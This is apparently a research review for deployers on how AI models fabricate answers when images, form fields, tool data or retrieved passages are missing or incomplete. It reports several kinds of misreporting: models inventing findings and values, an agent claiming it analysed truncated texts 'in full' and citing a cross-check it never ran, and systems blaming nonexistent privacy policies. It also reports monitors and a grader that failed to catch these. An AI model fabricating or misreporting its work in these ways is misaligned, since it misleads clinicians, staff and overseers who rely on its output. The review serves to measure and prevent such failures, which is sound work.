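| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 42.4% | 53.5% | 23.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.3% | 48.4% | 25.7% |
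| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 86.0% | 15.0% | 13.6% |

Gemma would pass a removal test perfectly, yet it kept almost half of its correct answers when the new X-ray contradicted them. In some of these cases, it probably misread the new X-ray rather than ignoring it. Mistral changed its answers about equally often in both kinds of swap, so its changes had little to do with the finding. A fifth model, LLaVA-Med-7B, output "yes" for every question it answered, whatever the image.

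Swapping an image is informative only if the new image supports a different answer. In *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025), reviewers checked each substitute image by hand, and all the models tested performed much worse when the new image called for a different answer.

Swapping images also changes everything else in the picture, such as the patient's build and the angle of the scan, so covering only the relevant area is more precise. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders*, masked the skin lesion in 200 photographs and asked MedGemma-4B, a small medical model, for a diagnosis. It abstained in only 12% of cases and otherwise defaulted to basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. When prompted to describe the visible features before deciding, it abstained in 72% but still gave a diagnosis in the rest. The new prompt also improved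 its accuracy on unmasked photographs, so the extra abstentions did not come from a general reluctance to answer.

### Newer models

Stronger models released since then have shown the most obvious failure less often in at least one test. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues, 2026) tested nine commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon. When given a uniform grey image instead of the scan in 183 cases, none of the models reported the finding, and each asked for a better image.

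This result is weaker evidence than it looks of how models behave when an upload fails. The models received a grey picture rather than a request with no image, and their instructions said they could ask for a better one. Phantom-0 used neither the grey picture nor that instruction, so comparing the two results doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the models themselves.

The same models did much worse when the image was real but the relevant part had been removed. The researchers used software to erase 219 lesions and fill the space with plausible tissue. The models still reported 41% to 62% of the erased lesions. The researchers also tried asking a subset of the models to be cautious, showing them solved examples and having them reason more, but none of these solved the problem.

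A model might also respond to traces of the editing, so the researchers made a second copy of each image, leaving the lesion intact and editing a patch of the same shape elsewhere. A model that relies on the lesion should stop reporting it only in the first copy. Each model's score was the share of first copies in which it did not report the lesion, minus the same share for second copies. A model that always answered correctly would score 1, and one that always gave the same answer would score 0. The nine models scored from 0.27 to 0.47.

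Erasing a finding from an image can leave signs of disease behind, and a model that reports the disease from those signs is not fabricating. Gurram and colleagues asked a radiologist and a gastroenterologist to read 36 erased images without knowing which images in the set had been edited. The specialists judged only 20 to be free of the finding, and the models still reported it 43.3% of the time on those 20. The true fabrication rate is therefore uncertain, but imperfect erasing does not explain all of the models' reports.

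The researchers also trained their own small model on edited images, and it reported only 9.6% of the erased lesions as still present. But it did no better than before this training on unedited colonoscopy video frames with and without a polyp, and in another test it answered "absent" for all 48 chest X-rays that showed a collapsed lung. Testers should therefore use natural pairs as well as edited ones, such as scans of one patient before and after treatment.

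### Scoring both kinds of error

A system that refuses everything has a fabrication rate of zero, so the tester also needs to measure the over-abstention rate, which is how often the system declines to answer when the information it needs is present. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* measured both rates for several versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using blank and wrong images to test for fabrication and valid images to test for over-abstention.

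| Version | Fabrication | Over-abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44.7% | 1.6% |
| Told to abstain if the image does not support an answer | 7.0% | 38.0% |
| Told to judge first whether the image supports the question | 0.8% | 71.4% |
| Trained on valid, blank and wrong images | 6.1% | 22.2% |

The version with the lowest fabrication rate declines most of the images it could have used. Training gave a better compromise than the simple instruction, but the trained model still declined more than a fifth of valid images. Repeating the training from a different random starting point considerably changed the balance between fabrication and over-abstention. Before comparing systems, the clinic has to decide how much over-abstention it can tolerate, because that depends on how easily staff can read the scan themselves.

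Testers often use another language model to score the replies, since reading thousands by hand takes too long. *Mirage* used GPT-5 and counted a reply as a fabrication unless it mentioned the missing image or showed uncertainty. Under that rule, an invented finding would not count as a fabrication if it was hedged, and a refusal might count as one if it gave a reason other than the missing image.

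*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* checked two automated judges against human labels for 420 replies. Two people labelled the replies, and a third settled their disagreements. Of every 100 replies that the better judge flagged as fabrications, about 60 were fabrications according to the human labels, and the judge missed about three more for every 100 it flagged. The other judge used the *Mirage* method, and only 48 in 100 of its flags were correct. The study included wrong images, which are harder to score than missing ones, so the error in *Mirage* itself may be smaller. A tester should still have people check a random sample of replies, including some that the judge did not flag.

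### How many trials are enough

A test with no fabrications does not prove that the rate is zero. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. With 300 clean trials, the bound is 3/300, or 1%. The exact figure is 0.99%, so the tester can say "under 1%" with 95% confidence. A single fabrication would raise the bound considerably.

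| Trials | Upper bound with no fabrications | Upper bound with one fabrication |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% |

Whether 1% is low enough depends on how often the input goes missing. Suppose the clinic reads 20,000 X-rays a year and 5% of uploads fail. That makes 1,000 missing images, so a fabrication rate of 1% would produce ten invented readings a year.

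By the same arithmetic, small tests can establish little. Gurram and colleagues decided in advance to accept an erasing tool only if the upper bound on the share of erased images that still showed the finding was at most 10%. With 36 images per tool and the slightly stricter two-sided interval they used, a tool could pass only if readers saw the finding in none of them. Phantom-0 has ten questions in each category, so a model that made no errors in a category could still have a true error rate of up to 26%.

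The bound applies only to the kind of request tested. Claude refused all 100 times when Vohra asked about a "skin lesion", which gives an upper bound of 3%. That bound does not hold for a "skin mole", where the rate was 94%. Running one prompt 300 times measures the rate for that prompt precisely but provides almost no information about other prompts.

Spreading the trials over ten wordings, with 30 runs each, is better but still tests only ten wordings. Even if the system invents nothing in all 300 runs, up to 26% of the wordings in use could still cause it to invent information. To support a claim about live use, the tester should draw 300 different cases at random from real requests, remove the input from each, and report results for any common wording or patient group separately. The tester can then run the same cases with the input intact to measure the over-abstention rate.

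Developers run some missing-image tests themselves, but these cannot cover a deployer's prompts and software. A system that passes these tests may also fail them after an update. Asadi and colleagues found that the newest version of a model could fabricate more often than an older one. The deployer should keep the test cases and rerun them whenever the model, the prompt or a data connection changes.

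## Output forms that leave no room for "unknown"

A removal test should use the same output form as the live system, because the form can determine whether a model reports that information is missing. Deployers often pass a model's answer to other software, which cannot reliably extract a date or a diagnosis from a paragraph, so they ask for JSON, a text format that gives every value a named field, such as `"total": 500`. A schema sets which fields the JSON must contain and which values each field allows.

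Some common settings can leave a model without an honest answer. A required field must always appear, and a minimum count sets the fewest entries a list may have. A closed list, or enum, accepts only the values the deployer has listed, such as "positive", "negative" and "mixed". Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, a guide for developers, includes an example whose text gives only an invoice's number, date and total, but the schema also requires a customer name and does not permit null, the JSON value for "nothing here". A model could still write "not stated" in that field because it accepts any text, but a closed list without that value would not allow it.

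### How software enforces a form

Deployers can show the model the schema and ask it to comply, or they can enforce the schema with constrained decoding. In constrained decoding, software converts the schema into a grammar, determines after each token which tokens the grammar allows next, and sets the probability of all others to zero (OpenAI, *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, 2024).

Suppose a model has to classify the mood of replies it never received, and it gives "no data" a probability of 96%, "mixed" 2%, "positive" 1.5% and "negative" 0.5% (these numbers are invented). If the list of allowed answers contains only the three moods, the software blocks "no data" and rescales the others to 50%, 37.5% and 12.5%. The output is then always a mood, and it doesn't show that the model gave "no data" a 96% probability.

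Enforcing a schema guarantees the format of the output but not its content. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), even models whose outputs fitted the schema more than 97% of the time got 17–31% of individual values wrong. OpenAI's current guide, *Structured Outputs*, warns that a model will always try to follow the schema, which can cause hallucinations when the input is unrelated to it. In *Structured output generating meaningless data*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer describes an email field filled with junk, apparently because the request contained no message.

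### One question in three formats

*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) measured how much the output form affects fabrication. The main test used 40 invented social media posts with engagement counts, such as 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but no reply text. Thirteen models had to describe how people reacted. Any specific claim about the replies was a fabrication, so a simple program could score the completed forms.

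Each model answered in prose, in a form that accepted "insufficient_evidence" or null, and in a form with required fields that accepted neither. The table shows the fabrication rate for each format.

| Model | Prose | Form with escape values | Form without escape values |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% (refused 74%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
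| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% (refused 100%) |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Eight other open models | 65–100% | 92–100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 fabricated once in 40 trials when it answered in prose, never when the form included an option such as "unknown", and every time when the form had no such option. For example, it reported that opinion was "mixed" and listed three themes from replies that did not exist.

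Usman derives two measures from the forms and wants developers to publish both. The coerced fabrication rate is the share of outputs that assert concrete values when the form has no escape values. The escape utilisation rate is 100% minus the fabrication rate when the form does have escape values. Deployers need both figures because a model can do well on one and poorly on the other. Haiku's coerced fabrication rate was zero because it always refused to fill in the form, but its escape utilisation rate was only 42%.

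GPT-5.5 is the only model in the table that went from almost never fabricating to always fabricating. The nine open models already fabricated in at least 65% of prose answers, so the form could not raise their rates much. Escape values barely helped them, and six of the nine fabricated every time. Usman writes that all nine ignored the option, which is slightly too strong, since Gemma 4 26B avoided fabricating in 40% of trials.

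In those trials, the models saw the schema but no software enforced it. Usman then ran about 200 trials on five open models with the schema enforced and the escape value permitted. The models used the escape value 12 times for the level of controversy, but never for the mood, the themes or the quoted reaction. They could therefore produce it, though the experiment does not show why they did so only for the level of controversy.

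Written instructions did not reliably prevent fabrication. In an earlier version of the task, telling models not to infer sentiment cut fabrication in prose responses from 39% to 4%. When models had to fill in a form with no option for "unknown", the same instruction made no difference to four of six models, including GPT-5.5. Opus mostly avoided fabricating with or without the instruction, while Phi-4, an open model, went from fabricating every time to returning null in every field. An instruction that works when a deployer tests it in prose could therefore fail after a switch to JSON.

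GPT-5.5 fabricated information in all 40 trials (95% interval 91–100%), a result too large to be chance. The evidence from the instruction test is much weaker because it had only ten trials per model. The study has a single author and uses synthetic, English-only inputs from two subject areas. Usman ran the commercial models through their developers' command-line tools, which may add hidden instructions.

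### Which fields attract invented values

In the other subject area, customer support, GPT-5.5 received 20 tickets that gave details such as priority and previous contacts but stated that nobody had transcribed the call. It again fabricated answers only when the form had no escape values, and in that condition it did so for all 20 tickets.

| Required field | Type | Tickets with an invented value |
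|---|---|---|
| Customer's sentiment | Closed list | 20 of 20 |
| Main complaints | List with a minimum count | 3 of 20 |
| Representative quote | Free text | 0 of 20 |

GPT-5.5 inferred that a customer was "frustrated" from a high priority and three previous contacts. In the quote field, it wrote "no quote available", because free text leaves room for a disclaimer. Vohra's X-ray experiment showed a similar difference between the prose and the diagnosis field. Usman also considers lists with a minimum number of items dangerous, though three cases in 20 are much weaker evidence than the closed list provides.

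None of the three Claude models fabricated anything about the customers, although Sonnet had invented public reactions in 90% of trials with the same kind of form. Usman suggests that safety training may discourage inventing an individual's words more than summarising a crowd's reactions. The ticket form also asked for an exact quote, which made fabrication more obvious. Results from one form therefore do not carry over to another. GPT-5.5 and all three Claude models filled in every field correctly when they received the transcript, so their refusals were not due to general caution.

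### When an honest answer breaks the software

Haiku and Opus avoided most fabrications by writing prose where the software expected JSON. A program that reads only JSON treats such a reply as a crash, so staff may look for a technical fault instead of the missing transcript. Usman calls this problem the refusal tax. On the social media posts, only GPT-5.5 with escape values produced no fabrications and no broken forms.

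On the support tickets, Opus returned valid JSON of its own design, with a status of "insufficient_data" and a reason. The reply still broke the schema, but a deployer can write software to recognise replies like this and show staff the reason.

Enforcement would normally block both kinds of refusal. OpenAI provides a separate refusal field, and Anthropic lets a refusal override the schema, but both describe these features as being for safety refusals. A missing transcript is not a safety matter, so the deployer has to design the schema so that the model can report it. Usman tested enforcement only on open models, so Haiku's refusals don't show what it would do under enforcement.

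### Minimum counts and padded lists

*PhantomFill* used inputs that contained nothing to report. More often, a document contains some of what the form asks for, but less than the minimum. In *Padding to k*, Barali and Paudel (2026) tested eight open models on 558 real documents, including emails, receipts, job adverts and medical case reports. They knew how many relevant items each document contained, from none to six, and asked the models for one, three or five. They registered their main comparisons before the full run.

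One email contained a single request, but the schema required at least three. Qwen3.5-9B returned the request, a sentence of background and the sign-off "Thanks, Alan". The sign-off was in the email, but nothing supported listing it as a request, so the entry was still a fabrication.

The table covers documents with fewer items than the three or five requested. Lists could be too long even when no count is requested, because models make ordinary extraction errors.

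| What the model received | Lists longer than the true count |
|---|---|
| No count | 34.5% |
| Maximum in the schema | 35.7% |
| "Up to" the number, in prose | 42.7% |
| Minimum in the schema | 55.4% |
| Minimum, plus a line allowing fewer | 31.0% |
| Minimum enforced by software | 90.1% |
| Minimum enforced, with "N/A" allowed | 51.0% |

To separate padding from ordinary errors, Barali and Paudel looked at documents for which a model's list had been exactly right when the prompt didn't specify a count. Asking for a minimum number of items made 35.2% of those lists too long, compared with 5.0% when asking for a maximum. They chose this comparison after seeing the data, but it agrees with the registered results.

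Padding is hard to detect because most of it is real text. Real text made up 62.9% of the extra entries when the schema showed a minimum, and 79.6% when software enforced it. Checking that each entry occurs in the document would have let through nearly half of the extra entries when the schema showed a minimum. These shares are approximate because they depend on an automated matcher that was correct for about 69% of the entries it labelled as invented.

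Adding the line that allowed fewer items removed the effect on average, but models then missed 24.3% of the true items, up from 17.0%. Longer reasoning did not help. Qwen3.5-9B padded far more often with reasoning switched on, even though its reasoning usually mentioned the shortfall.

Asking the model to try again made the problem much worse. Many programs send an invalid reply back to the model with an error message, and in Barali and Paudel's study the message repeated the minimum. Among the lists that Qwen3.5-9B had to redo because they were below the minimum, the share with too many items rose from 10.0% to 69.0%. A deployer can set up the same sequence by accident. Anthropic enforces only minimums of zero or one, and most of its software libraries move a higher minimum into the field's description, where the model sees it. The deployer's code may then reject short lists and ask again.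 The size of the effect on Claude is unknown because the study included no closed commercial models.

A minimum of one entry is far more common than a higher minimum, and it still has a large effect. On the 105 documents with no relevant items, models returned at least one entry 34.9% of the time when no count was specified and 82.4% of the time with an enforced minimum of one. Allowing "N/A" lowered the latter rate to 30.0%, so that option worked much better here than when several entries were required.

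### Rewriting a faulty form

Suppose the clinic also uses a language model to copy patients' smoking status and allergies from referral letters, with this schema:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "smoking_status": {"type": "string",
      "enum": ["never", "former", "current"]},
    "allergies": {"type": "array",
      "items": {"type": "string"}, "minItems": 1}
  },
  "required": ["smoking_status", "allergies"],
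  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

If a letter mentions neither subject, every valid reply contains an invented smoking status. The allergy list needs an entry even when the letter says that the patient has no allergies. A safer version is:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "smoking_source": {"type": ["string", "null"],
      "description": "Exact words from the letter, or null"},
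    "smoking_reason": {"type": "string",
      "enum": ["stated", "not_mentioned", "unreadable"]},
    "smoking_status": {"type": "string",
      "enum": ["never", "former", "current", "insufficient_evidence"]},
    "allergies_source": {"type": ["string", "null"],
      "description": "Exact words from the letter, or null"},
    "allergies_reason": {"type": "string",
      "enum": ["listed", "stated_none", "not_mentioned", "unreadable"]},
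    "allergies": {"type": "array", "items": {"type": "string"}}
  },
  "required": ["smoking_source", "smoking_reason", "smoking_status",
    "allergies_source", "allergies_reason", "allergies"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The smoking field now has a value for missing information, and the allergy list can be empty. The reason fields show whether an empty list means that the patient has no allergies or that the letter doesn't mention them. Software can search the letter for the words in each source field and pass the record to a person if the words are missing or a status has no source. This catches invented quotations, but not real ones that don't support the recorded information.

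OpenAI's models generate fields in schema order, so putting the source first makes the model write its evidence before the value. That should help, though neither study tested it. Anthropic does not allow its separate citation feature with JSON output, so the source also has to be part of the form. *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from a company that sells extraction software, found that general-purpose models return no source locations by default. It also identifies inventing values for blank fields as the characteristic failure on dense forms.

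In a closed list of allowed values, a word such as "insufficient_evidence" is a safer way to mark missing data than null. JSON Schema's *Get started* shows that null can be one of the listed values. If the list omits null, the standard does not permit it, even when the field's type does. In an example in OpenAI's guide, a temperature unit's type allows null, but its list contains only "F" and "C". Anthropic also limits each request to 16 fields that accept more than one type, and every field that accepts text or null counts toward that limit.

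Extra fields make a form more complex, which can cause schema enforcement to fail outright. Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026) found that the share of valid outputs fell from 51% to 37% when they switched from showing schemas to enforcing them in *ExtractBench*, an unrelated benchmark of the same name. All three providers they tested rejected the schema for CVs. A deployer with a long form may need to split it into several requests.

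### Checks before release

1. Search the schema for required closed lists without an escape value, and for minimum counts. Usman notes that a program flagging such closed lists would have caught every form that produced 100% fabrication.
2. Inspect the schema that actually reaches the model, since a software library may have changed it.
3. Run a removal test on the information behind each field in turn, using the final model, prompt and enforcement setting, and count fabrications and over-abstentions field by field.
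4. Repeat the test for every form and subject area.
5. Send escape values and empty lists through the software that reads the output. It should show them as missing, without crashing or turning them into zeros or defaults.
6. Trigger a refusal and an invalid reply. Staff should see what was missing, and a retry should not simply repeat the demand for a value.

In Usman's tests, an escape value alone was enough for GPT-5.5 and nearly enough for Opus 4.8. It was not enough for Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 or any of the nine open models. Asking those models in prose whether the information is present would probably not solve the problem, because they also fabricated in most prose answers. When an input is missing, the deployer's software should instead remove the fields that depend on it before calling the model. Anthropic's guide lists several newer Claude models, which a deployer should also test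 before relying on an escape value.

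## When searches, documents and tools return incomplete results

Removing the form fields that depend on a missing input works only if the software detects the gap before it calls the model. An agent requests much of its data while it works, so a gap can appear after the model has started the task.

### How a tool's reply reaches the model

The software first gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a short description and the inputs it requires. To find a bank balance, the model writes a call such as `get_balance("ACCT-88213-K")`. The software runs the call and appends the reply to the model's text, and the model continues writing. A reply usually contains a status, such as `ok` or `error`, followed by the data.

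The model sees only what the tool returns from the database. If a privacy filter replaced the balance with "[REDACTED]", or the connection dropped after half the rows, the status may still be `ok` and the failure go unreported, because `ok` often means only that the database answered.

### Failures that report success

Sethi and colleagues measured the effect of stating the failure in the tool's reply. They wrote 1,024 test items about 16 fictional internal systems, including banking, stock control and medical results. In each item, the model must call a tool to get an exact value that only the tool could supply, and the tool returns the same unusable reply on every attempt. The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Flash with a typical operator's prompt. It covers the 688 items where the tool's description included the requested field, so a model would be wrong to say it could not look up such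 values.

| Failure | What the tool returned | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|---|
| Server error | `error`, with a server code | 0.0% |
| Timeout | `error`, after the time limit | 0.0% |
| Redacted | `ok`, with "[REDACTED]" as the value | 45.3% |
| Corrupted | `ok`, with unreadable text such as `#Zx!!` | 23.3% |
| Stale | `ok`, with outdated information or an unavailable value | 18.6% |
| Wrong structure | `ok`, without the needed field | 14.0% |
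| Empty | `ok`, with no data | 8.1% |
| Truncated | `ok`, cut off before the value | 3.5% |

If the balance comes back as `#Zx!!`, an honest response is to report that the service returned an unreadable value, and a hedged one is to give `#Zx!!` with a warning. It is dishonest to state an invented figure such as $4,182.30, or `#Zx!!` itself, as the balance, or to claim that the model cannot access balances. Hedging occurred in only one of 5,111 responses. The rates combine invented values with relayed ones such as "[REDACTED]", which a person would notice sooner than a made-up balance, so the 45.3% may overstate the practical harm where people read the output.

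The operator's prompt told the model to base its answer on the value the tool returned. Removing that instruction lowered the overall rate of dishonest responses from 14.10% to 10.17%. Sethi and colleagues also read the standard prompts of nine frameworks (software kits for building agents), and none specified what the model should do when a tool fails. With the prompt from CrewAI, one of the nine, 24.67% of responses were dishonest, though this figure is only roughly comparable because the test procedure was simpler.

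The remedy they tested is a status line. Before answering, the model had to write either `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED`, and the instruction listed the kinds of reply that count as failed. Dishonest responses fell from 97 of the 688 (14.10%) to six (0.87%). With two other instructions, which told the model to check the reply but offered no failure status, the rates were 4.51% and 6.54%. The status line seems to work because, like an escape value in a form, it gives the model something it is allowed to write instead of an answer. It was less effective in the frameworks' own prompts, where it cut the rate from 13.41% to 3.56% for LlamaIndex and from 12.06% to 5.81% for smolagents.

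Software can also read the line. When the model wrote `FAILED`, the answer below it was an honest report more than 99.6% of the time, but 46–49% of responses without the line were fabrications.

Sethi and colleagues tested the line on only one model. They also used a benchmark in which every tool reply was unusable, so the experiment cannot show how often the line leads a model to declare failure when the data is fine. A deployer needs to measure that separately.

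### Half a sales table

Kaynar and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University tested Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 2,100 runs with a planted fault. The tasks used real files, databases and a local web server, and each had a second route to the right answer. The agents recovered and answered correctly in 45.6% of runs, failed honestly in 37.1% and fabricated in 17.3%.

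In the run with the half-read sales table, the agent presented $32,000 as the total "across all rows", but the missing rows held another $16,750, for a true total of $48,750. Doubling the agent's figure would have given $64,000, which is also wrong. The agent added correctly and every row it used was genuine. Its only false claim was that the total covered all the rows, and it could not have discovered the error from the rows it had.

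The 38.3% fabrication rate for such replies probably understates the danger of damaged data, because the fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it was applied, for instance when the reply had only one row.

Agents rarely retried when a fault returned truncated or malformed data. They repeated the call at most once in 554 of 609 runs, and 27.8% of those 554 ended in fabrication. A truncated reply is marked as successful, so nothing prompts a second attempt. Across all the lasting faults, agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in only 7.0% of runs. Retrying is probably a sign of honesty rather than its cause, since an agent that retries has already noticed the fault. Retrying would not have repaired the sales table either, because the fault damaged the reply again on every attempt.

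Another experiment changed only the reply, keeping the task and the point of failure the same. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs with misleading partial data, 19.8% with a valid but empty result and 16.0% with an explicit statement that the data was unavailable. Correct answers rose from 42.0% with partial data to 60.5% with the explicit statement, presumably because agents then looked for the second route. The benefit varied by model, with fabrication falling from 25% to zero for DeepSeek-V4 but only from 37% to 33% for Llama 3.1 8B.

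### What the four-stage checker missed

Kaynar and colleagues also built a monitor that supervises an agent once an error has appeared and checks its final answer in four stages:

1. Code rejects the answer if none of its main values appears in any tool reply.
2. If the answer contains no value that code can check, the monitor asks the agent to restate its result.
3. For sums, averages and counts, code recalculates the figure from the rows the agent received and rejects a mismatch.
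4. A language model checks whether the answer addresses the question that the task asked.

The agent can revise a rejected answer once. An earlier version of the check simply asked a language model whether the answer was fabricated. It rejected 118 answers, including 39 correct ones and 46 wrong ones.

With the full monitor, fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs and correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. The monitor caught invented values that appeared in no tool reply and totals that did not match the rows. It helped much less on truncated data, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. Without the fourth stage, the rate was 40.7%, no better than with no monitor.

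The monitor missed truncated data for two reasons. It starts working after an error, and a truncated reply contains none, so it never acted in 224 of 324 such runs. Even when it does act, it accepts the sales total of 32,000, because the total comes from real rows and recalculating it from those rows gives the same figure. General grounding checkers have the same weakness, because they compare an answer with what the system received.

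Telling the agents never to invent data did not help with truncated replies either, and 40% of runs still ended in fabrication. Explicit reasoning before each action reduced fabrication on truncated data, which rose from 38% to 52% when the researchers removed that step.

### How the studies differ

Both teams found that a plausible but unusable reply is more dangerous than a clear refusal. Their rates for truncation differ because truncation can either remove the one value requested or leave rows that an agent can still add up. Deployers should therefore worry most about truncation when an agent gives a total, count or comparison, or says that something does not exist.

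The teams also count fabrication differently. Kaynar and colleagues include any wrong value stated as fact, even though it can be an ordinary mistake in a long task. That may partly explain why their agents fabricated in 15.3% of runs after the operating system denied access to a file, while Sethi and colleagues found no dishonesty after a declared error.

The definition of fabrication matters even more when tools return empty replies. In *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, Singh (2026) gave four older models, including GPT-4o, tool replies that reported success but were empty, null, malformed or truncated. Singh counted 56.6% of the 396 responses as fabrications, including one that said no profile data was available for a user. That is a reasonable reading of an empty list with a success code. The list looks the same whether the user has no profile or the search failed, so only the tool's designer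 can remove the ambiguity.

Singh also found that a prompt stressing privacy and data security can lead a system to blame a nonexistent policy when a connection is broken, so staff who read "privacy restrictions" have no reason to check the database. Such responses rose from one in 396 to 15 in 380, and nine of the 15 concerned medical records.

### Documents that match the question but lack the answer

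Many deployers use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers questions from the deployer's own documents. Software splits the documents into short passages and converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a question arrives, the software converts it the same way and finds the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. It often reorders these passages with a second model, then gives the top few to the language model.

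*Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) shows that each step in retrieving text for a model can lose the answer. In one case, splitting the document into passages cut off the sentence saying that a company's new platform was for online booking, and left a passage that mentioned only "this user-friendly platform". In another, the search missed the reason the Philippines has so many typhoons because the passage said "the country" instead of naming it. In a third, the reordering step dropped the passage saying that one defendant got eight years in prison, and the model replied that the other defendant, who got four years, had the longer sentence.

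An automatic classifier traced 560 of the system's 832 wrong answers in English to steps before the language model. That count is approximate because the classifier and human annotators agreed on the responsible step only 57.8% of the time. Splitting the text by sentences and passing on more passages reduced the wrong answers to 534.

Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) point out in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* that this kind of search always returns its closest passages, even when none of them contains the answer. Unlike a database, it does not report that it found nothing. The paper's example is the question of when the director of *Parasite* was born. One passage names Bong Joon-ho as the director and another gives his birth year. If the search returns a passage about the film's awards instead of the second one, both passages are on topic but the year is missing.

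In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call passages sufficient if they support a plausible answer to the question. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for the question of which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. Software can check for sufficiency on live questions because the check doesn't require knowing the correct answer. A language model's labels matched human labels for 93% of 115 examples. The check doesn't cover whether the passages are accurate, so an outdated document can be sufficient and wrong.

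Joren and colleagues found that models abstained less often when given documents. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question without documents but only 18.6% with them, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 84.1% to 52%. Some of this drop was appropriate because some of the documents contained the answer. But models also answered many questions wrongly when the documents were insufficient. They were right in 35–62% of such cases, through memory, inference or luck. A reliably remembered fact is not a fabrication, but the documents don't support it, and someone using a document search will probably assume they do.

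Later work shows that the problem persists. Chen and colleagues told 12 open models to reply "unanswerable" when the passages lacked the answer. The models still answered 40.0% to 99.3% of the unanswerable questions, and some declined more than a quarter of the answerable ones. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 30 models and found that accuracy in deciding when to refuse fell below 50% on tasks with several documents. Neither larger models nor longer reasoning improved that accuracy.

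One small test seems to contradict this. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, asked models three-part questions with notes that covered only some parts. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71% of the uncovered parts and Llama 3.1 8B on 90%. One sentence telling them to answer only from the notes cut those rates to 0% and 6%. The results probably differ because Mohammadi's notes left a topic out, whereas many of Chen and colleagues' passages came close to answering the question. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, similarly found that instructing small models to abstain worked when the evidence was missing but failed when a passage contained a plausible wrong answer.

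Deployers can also check whether the retrieved passages are sufficient before the model answers. Chen and colleagues' scorer combines three signals: whether the passages cover every part of the question, whether any passage offers an answer, and whether a small language model judges the set sufficient. Given a sufficient and an insufficient set for related questions, it ranked the sufficient one higher 83.7% of the time, compared with 78.4% for a leading commercial model. It takes 36.5 milliseconds, which is fast enough to run on every question, but it makes too many mistakes to be the only safeguard.

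Another option is to use a search that returns nothing when the information is missing. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) describes an agent that does this by searching for exact combinations of words. When researchers removed the passages needed to answer a question, this agent refused to answer 82.8% of the time, compared with 76.7% for an agent with ordinary search, and gave unsupported wrong answers 8.3% of the time, compared with 12.8%.

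### Research reports written without the research

Deep-research agents run many searches and then write a long report with citations, so they carry the risks of both tools and documents. The finished report rarely shows which searches failed.

The phone maker OPPO's AI team examined about 1,000 such reports in *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) and sorted their failures into 14 types. The most common type was invented content, such as methods, data or cases with no basis, which made up 18.95% of failures. Failure to gather enough outside information came second, at 16.30%. These percentages are shares of the failures, not of reports or statements.

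Perplexity's agent had to review 20 years of research on corrosion inhibitors using specialist databases. It planned 11 chapters, found that it could not access the databases, and filled every chapter anyway. Another model, Kimi K2, reported an "audited" annual return of 30.2% over 20 years for a private investor's fund. The OPPO team considers this figure likely fabricated because such data is generally not public.

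The tasks probably encouraged agents to invent information. One required at least 6,000 words and 30 references, and others required interviews that an agent cannot conduct. Such assignments have no place to report that part of the work was impossible.

Citations do not prove that the research took place. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that 3–13% of cited web addresses were invented. Even a real page may not support the claim. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) found that 10–20% of claims in financial reports could not be verified from their citations. One report said that the UK competition authority had closed an Amazon investigation in February 2024, but the cited page gave the date as 3 November.

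Agents can even ignore an explicit warning. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a case in which DeepSeek-V4-Pro downloaded two historical texts and received notices that the content had been truncated. In its report, the agent nevertheless claimed to have coded both texts "in full" and described a cross-check that its code had never performed. An automatic grader gave the report full marks.

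### Changes at the tool boundary

The most promising place to prevent these errors is the code between the tool and the model, which can check each reply and flag failures the tool didn't report before the model sees them. For a bank balance, the code would check that the field exists and contains a number, and that the balance is recent enough. If the field contains null, "[REDACTED]" or unreadable text, the code would replace the status `ok` with an error and a reason.

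Sethi and colleagues propose this conversion as future work, so the evidence for it is indirect. Their model reported declared failures honestly, and Kaynar and colleagues' agents fabricated less than half as often when an explicit denial replaced partial data. The weaker result for Llama 3.1 8B suggests some small models fabricate even after a clear error.

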